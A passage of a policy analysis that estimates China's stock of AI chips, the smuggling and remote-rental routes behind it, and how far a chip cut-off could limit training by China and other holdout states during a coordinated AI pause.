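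Grunewald's forecast for H200s was therefore far too high if only chips in the mainland count, and somewhat too low if chips in Hong Kong count too. Grunewald probably underestimated Huawei. A quarter of the forecast is 200,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents (155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents) from the Institute for Progress, another American think tank. If Epoch AI is right, the year's total would fall within Grunewald's interval even without the H200s.

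Adding these figures to the stock at the end of 2025 gives roughly 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents in mainland China at the end of 2026. This estimate does not account for chips smuggled during the year, chips from Huawei's domestic competitors, or chips that have failed. The H200s in Hong Kong could add another 600,000 within weeks if Beijing changed its mind. Export controls could not prevent this, because those chips are already on Chinese territory.

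### How smugglers get chips into China

A smuggling operation usually begins with a legal sale. A company outside China, often in Southeast Asia, orders servers and claims it will install them in its own data centre. Brokers then repack the servers and send them on to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes the same elements in five American prosecutions: companies that looked legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. Once the chips reach China, they are easy to sell because selling them there is legal.

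The largest known case involves employees of Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse them of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China within a few weeks in April and May 2025, but other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did.

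In another large case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. American officials became suspicious in 2024 and inspected the company in June 2025, and a criminal investigation followed. The US government has announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

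Smaller cases continue to appear. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that in October 2026 the American authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company, accusing him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. In Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, prosecutors say that a network sent 74 servers to China before the coast guard seized another 56. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, the charges include forgery and breach of trust because Taiwan has yet to bring its own controls into line with the American ones. Prosecutors there are therefore relying on laws written for other purposes.

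Epoch AI's total of 660,000 combines estimates from two methods. For the first, Epoch starts with the public allegations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and discounts those that may be false. It then assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all diversion, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent, which gives an estimate of 530,000. For the second, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers in China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), which gives 700,000. The two estimates roughly agree, but their intervals are so wide that some overlap was almost certain.

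ChinaTalk's lower figure is not independent either, because it and Epoch AI's second method both build on work that Grunewald and Tim Fist did for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A single new case can also change the result a lot. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when it added the Super Micro indictment to its simulation.

Customs records provide some separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling on that scale through one route alone would be hard to reconcile with the lowest estimates.

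### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can pay to use one in a foreign data centre. Its engineers log in over the internet, run their job and download the results, which can include a trained model. For years this was mostly legal. American rules restricted shipping chips to Chinese companies, but BIS had advised that selling computing time was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology.

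ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about a million H100-equivalents in this way, more than from any other single source. Most of them are in Southeast Asia. The largest uncertainty in the estimate is the size of a cluster that Oracle, an American company, runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in the region.

The delay in communicating with China does not seem to be a serious obstacle to using these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspects it is. During training the chips exchange data constantly with each other, and those in one data centre can do so quickly wherever the customer is. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a greater obstacle. *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, in The Indian Express, reports that researchers have found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models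 that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to import. The patterns cannot show whether the developers rented those chips or bought them from smugglers.

The US government moved against renting in two steps. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences to obtain advanced chips, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). That guidance let data centres keep using the chips they had (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). In November BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access itself, effective 19 November.

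The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates the limit at about 758 H100s, or five racks of Blackwell chips. Data centres that share work count as one. Sellers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator will not answer, BIS presumes the seller knew of a violation.

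The rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator now needs permission to switch them to serving Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

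The rule has several gaps as a tool for enforcing a pause. It does not apply to data centres in the United States. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, and BIS can approve other uses case by case. The limit is also generous compared with the MIRI draft, since 758 H100s would reach that draft's training cap in about fifteen days. The rule may not survive a court challenge either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to regulate a service, since BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access that has not passed.

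Even so, the industry expects the rule to matter. Tencent's president said it "sets everyone back in China". The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecasts the rule could cost Nvidia $44 to $62 billion of data-centre sales next year. At the prices in the Super Micro case, that much money would buy 2.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips in mainland China. Not all of them would have served Chinese customers, because the rule also restricts ordinary sales to the listed countries. But the amount suggests renting was about to become by far China's largest source of computing power.

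### Which routes would close at once

The coalition could end licensed sales in a day. It could also quickly stop companies based in its member states from renting chips to Chinese customers, wherever the data centres are. If Oracle locked ByteDance out of the Johor cluster, ByteDance would lose the computing power immediately, though it would keep any models it had already downloaded.

The coalition has less control over data centres that belong to Malaysian, Emirati or Chinese companies. It can threaten to stop selling them chips, which works on an operator that wants to expand. But an operator that has no room for more chips and has a Chinese customer willing to pay a premium might accept that penalty. Only the host government could then shut off the customer's access, and none of the main host countries in Southeast Asia is in the coalition.

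A ban on renting could also increase smuggling. Operators that lose their Chinese customers would have spare chips, and a broker may offer more for them than any legal buyer would.

Smuggling would shrink but persist. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025. If better enforcement stopped three quarters of that flow, 120,000 would still arrive each year. Enforcement has become stricter. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations and subpoenaed Nvidia for information about the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. But prosecutions usually come a year or more after the chips have left.

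### Location checks

Chips that report where they are would help inspectors notice a diversion sooner. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

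If a chip supposedly in Johor replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres, so it can't be in southern China, which is about twice as far away. A slower reply doesn't prove that the chip has been moved, because ordinary network delays could explain it. A smuggler can't make the signal travel faster, but can try to extract the chip's key or disconnect the chip. If a chip stopped replying, inspectors would know that something was wrong, but not where the chip had gone. If Megaspeed's processors had supported such checks, Nvidia might have noticed within days that 50,000 chips were missing.

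Location checks still appear to be voluntary. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require them on export-controlled chips. Hindustan Times reports that bills against selling chip technology to China had stalled for more than a year before support for them grew in December 2026. Morrison Foerster lists no location-check requirement among the changes in the November rule, so BIS relies on what sellers and data centres tell it. A new law would also come too late for chips already in China.

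### How fast the stock wears out

ChinaTalk's count includes any chips that have since burnt out, and data-centre companies rarely publish failure rates. The best-known record comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Over 54 days, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted training 220 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip, about 9 percent of the chips would be lost in a year at that rate. The true share was probably lower, because a restart or repair fixes some faults. But the chips were fairly new, and older ones may fail more often.

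| Chips lost each year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 86 percent | 77 percent |
| 9 percent | 75 percent | 62 percent |
| 20 percent | 51 percent | 33 percent |

At a 9 percent annual failure rate, a stock of 2.5 million H100-equivalents would lose 225,000 in the first year. Huawei supplied about 380,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 with processors that use slower Chinese memory. Failures would have to reach about 15 percent of the stock a year to offset that supply, so wear alone is unlikely to produce a hardware freeze.

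Companies often retire chips that still work, because newer ones do more with the same electricity and floor space. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, so a chip soon looks outdated. But a holdout with no access to newer chips has little reason to retire old ones. An H100 costs about $25,000 to buy and roughly $1,000 a year to power at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so ten years of electricity would cost less than half the purchase price.

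A holdout could also make its chips last longer by running them slower and cooler, which reduces wear. Engineers can reuse working parts from broken servers, and a training program that saves its progress often loses only minutes of work when a chip fails. Nvidia has never supported the chips smuggled into China, so their owners already have to maintain them without its help. It is unclear how well they do this, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether engineers outside Nvidia can easily repair its hardware.

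### Warning and stockpiling

Chips hardly wear in storage, so a holdout that expects a cut-off can buy spares years ahead. After warnings of the 2024 ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), China bought millions of HBM stacks in the weeks before it took effect. An agreement among five governments would probably give more notice than that. The MATCH Act, a bill that would extend American limits on chipmaking machines to allied suppliers, would give those allies eight months to comply, according to Hindustan Times, or 150 days, according to IO+.

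Smugglers working at the 2025 pace would bring about 320,000 H100-equivalents into China in eight months, and a coming ban would probably make them work faster. When Washington blocked the H20 between April and July 2025, they moved in more than $1 billion of other chips. Licensed sales could add much more if they continued during the notice period. Washington has approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200. If each could buy 100,000, as ByteDance and Tencent reportedly can, they could import a million, about half of what China held at the end of 2025.

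China refused H200s for most of 2026 because it expected Chinese factories to replace them, and perhaps because it expected the offer to last. An announced pause would end that second expectation, and the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be the first to move.

The coalition could reduce stockpiling by suspending shipments while the five governments negotiate. The November rule is a precedent for acting before consultation. It took effect within four days of its announcement, and BIS is accepting comments only now that it is in force. A suspension would leave smuggling as the main way to stockpile, but each government would lose trade before it knew whether there would be an agreement.

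A coalition that expected a pause in several years could also prefer renting chips to selling them until then. A Chinese company that rents chips from an American one can stockpile only the models it trains, and it loses access to the chips whenever the coalition decides to cut it off. Current American policy instead restricts renting to limit what Chinese developers can do today, which gives them more reason to own chips that nobody can switch off.

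## How much training a cut-off state could still do

If a cut-off began at the end of 2026, China would start with roughly 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents. From that stock, one can work out the largest training run China could complete, how that limit would change over five years, and how far better methods could make up for missing chips.

### The largest run

The estimates in this section assume 16-bit arithmetic, 35 percent utilisation (the share of a chip's top speed achieved in practice) and runs of 100 days, so one H100 performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP per run. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, which would give almost three times as much.

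One forecast put the chips that China would acquire in 2026 at the equivalent of 320,000 B300s. Each B300 performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, so in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) they could perform

320,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP

That is roughly five times the compute used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4's training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run at the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP would need only about 330 H100s for the same 100 days.

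Denial alone would take decades to enforce a cap that low, even if smuggling and Chinese production both stopped. A stock of 2.5 million H100-equivalents would take about 95 years to shrink to 330 if 9 percent of the chips failed each year, and 40 years if 20 percent did. The lowest cap that denial alone could enforce today is about 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the size of a training run that used every chip in China.

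No training run would use every chip, because hundreds of companies own them and developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users. If a fifth of the stock were used for one run, it could perform 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4's training compute.

Chinese developers have trained on a much smaller scale so far. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. About 1,900 H100s could do that in 100 days. A speculative estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A run on a fifth of the stock would be 100 times larger than that, though newer Chinese models may have taken more than Qwen3-Max. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes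 nearly three years, so China could sustain the industry's usual growth for that long without adding a chip, if it could pool the ones it has.

Pooling chips would be difficult. If a run divides its work equally between fast and slow chips, the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Data also moves more slowly between racks than within them. Epoch AI notes that each chip in an Nvidia Blackwell rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in the rack, but only 100 to chips outside it. Using Chinese processors would add software problems, such as those that caused DeepSeek's attempt to train on Ascend chips to fail. The government would probably start with imported chips, of which China held about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

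### Five years under a cut-off

The cases below start with a Chinese stock of 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Each year, they add Chinese output and leakage and subtract the 9 percent of chips that fail. They leave out chips that China rents abroad.

In a **complete cut-off**, the coalition withholds all chips, memory, machines and spare parts from January 2027, and nothing leaks. Chinese factories keep making 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, the number Huawei made in 2026 with Chinese memory. They add some capacity with tools already in storage, but lose as much when scanners wear out.

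In the **leaky cut-off** scenario, the cut-off starts on the same date, but some tools and parts still get through. China produces 750,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 and 1.4 million in 2028, in line with Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei, and its output then grows by 50% a year. Smugglers bring in another 500,000 a year, about as many as in 2025.

**Late cut-off.** The coalition waits until January 2032, the earliest date in the AI Futures Project's forecast for a commercially viable Chinese scanner. Until then, China's stock grows as in the leaky case. Afterwards nothing leaks, but Chinese factories make 6 million H100-equivalents a year without foreign help, half of Epoch AI's low estimate for 2030.

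| Case | Stock at the start | Stock after five years | Largest run then, on a fifth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete cut-off, and Chinese production also stops | 2.5 million | 1.6 million | 0.9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Complete cut-off | 2.5 million | 3.6 million | 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Leaky cut-off | 2.5 million | 14.5 million | 8.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Late cut-off | 14.5 million | 34 million | 20 × 10^27 FLOP |

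A complete cut-off would slow the growth of China's hardware to 8 percent a year, from 42 percent in the leaky case. That is just short of a hardware freeze, which would require Chinese output to fall below about 225,000 H100-equivalents in the first year. The failure rate makes only a modest difference. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, the final stock would be 4.2 million, and if 20 percent failed, it would stay at 2.5 million.

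Chinese production matters much more than smuggling. In the leaky case, Chinese factories supply three quarters of the chips that are working after five years, and smugglers supply about a seventh. Over that period, the coalition would gain more by withholding machines, parts and memory tools than by catching smugglers. In the late case, it would gain very little from either. China would no longer need the machines, and stopping the smugglers would cut its supply by 500,000 H100-equivalents a year when it makes 6 million itself.

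### How fast methods improve

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates the effect of better methods from that of larger runs by fitting models' test results to an equation:

ability = 0.168 × ln(training FLOP) + quality of methods

Among leading models, the last term rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from larger runs alone, developers would have had to multiply their FLOP by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, so algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year. If runs grow fivefold a year, the first term rises by 0.27 a year, so larger runs and better methods have contributed almost equally. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates ranging from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement.

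The best-known earlier estimate, from Ho and colleagues (2024), is lower. They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for pre-training, the first stage of training, fell by a factor of three each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar figures, including a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a factor of four each year.

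MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. For each of several levels of ability, it measures how quickly the size of the smallest training run to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was about sixtyfold. Individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the average was high because of models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for poor methods. Recalculating without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16. The commenter still predicted that the computation needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall about thirteenfold in a year, from 3.8 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If that is right, 100 H100s could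 train an equally good model in 100 days without exceeding the MIRI draft's cap.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1× to 50× |
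| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI, overall view | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The yearly gain in training efficiency is the most uncertain input to the model. Raising utilisation from 20 to 50 percent makes a run 2.5 times larger, whereas a threefold yearly gain in efficiency adds up to 243-fold over five years, and a sixtyfold gain to nearly 800 million-fold. The last figure is not a serious forecast, because it extends a trend measured over about two years. But even the threefold rate has a larger effect than the difference in hardware between the leaky and complete cases. After five years China has four times as many chips in the leaky case, and better methods would make up that difference in 15 months at the threefold rate, or four months at the sixtyfold rate.

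Delay would therefore hurt the coalition in two ways. By 2032, China would have almost six times as many chips as now, and at the lowest rate of algorithmic progress, each FLOP would achieve 243 times as much as it does now.

### Chinese models as a test

Chinese companies already train with far less computing power than their American competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chinese models would be far behind if their quality depended only on hardware.

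Chinese AI models are only months behind the leading ones. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of test results, and many of these open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI's separate comparison by country found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than fourteen.

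Public tests may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between them and the frontier is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026, although the tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, the model scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On a programming test that CAISI had not published, they scored 44 and 78 percent.

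Newer Chinese models have not clearly changed this. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the programming work that made Anthropic's revenue grow. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 thinks Kimi K3 makes the American lead less obvious. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still listed GLM-5.3 as six to seven months behind in cyber ability.

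These lags are about what the model predicts. If the leader's runs grow fivefold a year in FLOP and efficiency improves tenfold, the leader's effective computing (FLOP multiplied by efficiency) grows fiftyfold. A follower with the same methods and a tenth of the computing power would then be seven months behind. The lag would be ten months if efficiency improved threefold a year, and five months if it improved sixtyfold.

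GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 fit this picture. They have similar scores on Epoch AI's index, 150.0 and 148.2. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and, if Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right, took about a tenth of the computation to train. A single pair can be misleading, though. Grok 4 took 86 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower.

### What followers borrow

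The calculation assumes that followers have the leader's methods, and during a pause they might not. Chinese developers read published research, study released models and can train on the answers that foreign models give, a practice called distillation. Distillation can save a lot of computation. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, for 3 percent of the computation. Estimates of training FLOP normally leave out the larger model's computation, so distilled models look more efficient than the whole process is.

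Nobody has measured how much of China's closeness to the leading models comes from copying. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its central estimate and still finds a sixfold yearly gain, so copying cannot explain all of that gain. But the models in its sample improved while research circulated and training runs grew, and a pause would end both in the coalition's countries.

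During a pause, Chinese developers would keep every published paper, open-weight model and model answer they had saved. They could use these to reach the level at which the coalition stopped, and they could pool chips to train on a larger scale than they do now. Together, these would probably let them close their eight-month lag quickly.

Going further would be harder. Distillation makes it easier to match a stronger model, but once the coalition has stopped, there is no stronger foreign model to copy. Chinese developers would have to find new methods and make better training data themselves. MIRI's high efficiency estimates, sixteenfold to sixtyfold, are a poor guide to this stage because they measure how quickly followers catch up.

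Efficiency gains may also depend on runs getting larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and data. If much of the measured progress comes from running a few such ideas at larger scale, it would slow once China had pooled its chips and its runs had stopped growing.

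The evidence for this is thin because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the rest is extrapolation. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training runs, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. China could keep improving its data during a pause, though it would need chips to generate and test it.

The next table shows how fast an isolated China could advance beyond the paused frontier. It assumes that ability rises by the same amount each time effective computing doubles, and compares China's growth with the fiftyfold yearly growth used above.

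| China's yearly gain in efficiency | Pace under a complete cut-off | Pace under a leaky cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 61% of the earlier pace | 68% |
| 3× | 30% | 37% |
| 1.5× | 12% | 19% |

The lowest rate illustrates severe isolation and is below most published estimates. Stopping the leaks slows China by only seven percentage points at any of these rates, while reducing efficiency gains from tenfold to threefold slows it by about 31. China's progress therefore depends more on what its researchers can learn and discover than on how complete the cut-off is. A coalition that denied China chips but let its own companies publish new methods would lose most of the effect.

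AI systems might also do the research. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, these systems could speed up their own improvement on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI reports estimates above and below that threshold. According to the review, a shortage of computation will probably prevent the fastest outcomes, but there is still about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. In that case no plausible limit on hardware would hold China back.

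### Experiments, reinforcement learning and users

New methods need testing, and small tests can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that some ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A holdout would have plenty of computing power for medium-sized tests. In 100 days, 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 300 runs of 10^24 FLOP, or 50 runs the size of Kimi K2.5. But the holdout could run few tests close to the size of its largest training run, because each one would take chips from that run.

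Reinforcement learning would compete for the same stock of chips, though China's H20s suit it well. Chips that only generate answers exchange less data than chips that update the model together, so scattered data centres could contribute.

Serving users also takes chips, and demand would grow as models improved. A government could ration users' access to make more chips available for training, but its companies and ministries would lose some of the benefits for which it had refused the pause. It could also give its best models more computing time for each answer, which a training cap doesn't cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that extra computing time improves results after training.

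### Training across many sites

Distributed training splits one run between clusters in different places, which must regularly combine their updates to the model over slow connections. Barnett puts the parameters of the top open-weight models at around one terabyte. Sending that much data over a 100-gigabit-per-second line would take 80 seconds, far too long to repeat after every training step. Developers can have each cluster train for longer between exchanges or compress the data it sends, but the clusters' versions of the model then diverge, which can make training less efficient.

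Better techniques for training across data centres would help a holdout pool its own chips. If China could train across ten large data centres as efficiently as in one, it could use a larger share of its existing chips for its largest training run, without moving them or building a single site with enough electricity for all of them.

A cut-off state could also use chips in other countries through distributed training. If distance caused no losses, 21 of the 16-chip clusters that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could complete a run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, those clusters would cost around $10 million. A run the size of Grok 4's would need more than 10,000 clusters, which would be much harder to buy and connect in secret.

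Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for the pattern of data that a distributed run produces. These measures could work in countries that enforce the pause. Inside China, the coalition would have to rely on its intelligence agencies, which might discover a distributed run but could not switch it off.

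## Holdouts other than China

Most states make no AI chips. If one of them refused to join a pause, the coalition could stop its stock of AI chips from growing by denying it export licences, as long as nobody else sold it chips. The United States would be much harder to constrain, even harder than China, because American companies own most of the world's AI chips and the other four supplier states would have to impose the pause on it.

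### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) imports all its advanced chips and plans to import many more. In May 2025 it broke ground on a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the campus the largest such project outside the United States. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026).

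An H100 uses a little over a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. The first 200 megawatts could power about 175,000 of them, which in 100 days could do as much computing as xAI used to train Grok 4. The full campus could power about 4.4 million, more than China's whole stock. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so the totals in H100-equivalents could be higher.

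Saudi Arabia's projects run through Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns. In October 2026 Humain added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The remaining 34 megawatts could power about 30,000 H100s.

Ownership matters because a coalition can give orders to an American company more easily than to a Gulf state. The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, the Emirati company that leads the Abu Dhabi consortium, but G42 plans to become an American company with mostly American investors, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Microsoft and OpenAI have also planned data centres in the UAE.

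American policy has made it easier for the UAE to build up a stock of chips. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the country into a more favoured export group. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that no other Middle Eastern state, including Saudi Arabia, has this status. UAE government agencies can now receive advanced chips without a licence, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) points out that these agencies include the armed forces. Chips on a military base would probably be the hardest for inspectors to reach. G42 can also buy without a licence, but only until April 2027 unless it has become an American company by then.

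The UAE might also persuade Washington to exempt it from a cut-off. It won its new status after fighting alongside the United States against Iran. Hindustan Times adds that the UAE's national security adviser and others agreed in January 2025 to buy 49 percent of a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

### India and Russia

India's own stock is smaller. In 2025 the government said its subsidised national pool had about 38,000 AI processors of various makes. If all were as fast as an H100, they could perform about 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4. American companies plan to build on a much larger scale in India, and in October 2025 Google announced a gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam. If Google owned and ran the chips there, India would not control the computing power it hosted.

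Russia has been under broad Western export controls since 2022. Yandex's Chervonenkis, Russia's fastest supercomputer when it entered the world rankings in 2021, had 1,592 Nvidia A100s, equal to about 500 H100s. Russia has probably smuggled in more chips since, but it can't easily get around the controls by building abroad. The legal news site Mondaq describes a licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which also covers Russian ones because Russia is in the same country group as China.

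### What the coalition could withdraw

A holdout would lose cloud services first, because American companies could lock out local customers immediately. The host government might respond by seizing the data center, but its engineers would then have to get the machines running without the owner's staff, passwords or management software.

Cutting off new chips would take effect more slowly, because a holdout could still install those it had already received. Khazna, the company building the Abu Dhabi data centres, kept building during the war with Iran because it had bought equipment early and stored hundreds of items on site. A government that expected a cut-off could stockpile chips in the same way.

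Spare parts would matter more as the stock of chips aged. Most importers have no experience of maintaining chips without Nvidia's help, which China has done for years. Importers would also struggle to replace anything lost in a war. Khaleej Times reports that drone attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE during the conflict. Ending software support would do the least harm at first because installed software would keep working, but engineers would have to fix new faults themselves.

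If a country makes no AI chips, its stock shrinks unless enough are smuggled in to replace those that fail. If the UAE had 175,000 H100s and 9 percent failed each year, it would lose about 16,000 in the first year. A hardware freeze would hold as long as smugglers brought in fewer than that. This is a thin margin, since smugglers are thought to have taken over 30 times as many chips into China in 2025. To double the UAE's stock in five years, however, they would have to deliver nearly 60,000 a year.

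The strictest test, preventing every run above the cap, is harder to pass even with these states. Yandex's 2021 machine could exceed the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Russia's known machines, India's national pool and the first stage of the Abu Dhabi campus could not reach a cap of 10^27. But the campus could exceed that cap once it had about 400 megawatts of H100s, or less with newer chips. The coalition's power over the UAE is therefore greatest now and will shrink with each large shipment of chips.

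Importers are also the most likely to give in, because the coalition has a lot to offer them. G42 sold its stake in Huawei and cut its ties with Chinese technology companies to protect its access to American chips, according to Soha's *UAE nhận đặc quyền chưa từng có*, an article in Vietnamese. Giving up a supplier is a much smaller concession than giving up large-scale training and accepting inspectors. Still, a coalition could offer chips for permitted uses, which would cover most of what a Gulf state needs to diversify its economy. For countries that need more persuasion, Scher and colleagues suggest ordinary economic sanctions. These may not be enough, since Russia continued its war in Ukraine for years despite losing access to Western chips and much else.

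### Chinese exports

All of this assumes that China sells the importer nothing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 was equal to about 880,000 H100s. Less than 2 percent of that would replace the UAE's yearly losses, and a tenth would increase its initial stock by half in a year.

China has little reason to export on that scale while a shortage of memory limits its own supply. Exports would become more attractive as Chinese production grew, because they could earn money, secure oil and keep other states outside the pause with China. The coalition's refusal to sell chips would also remove G42's reason for avoiding Huawei. Denying chips to importers could therefore work well in 2027 but poorly by 2030, even if the coalition enforced it just as strictly.

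If China joined the pause, the problem would mostly disappear, because nobody outside the agreement could supply importers with many advanced chips.

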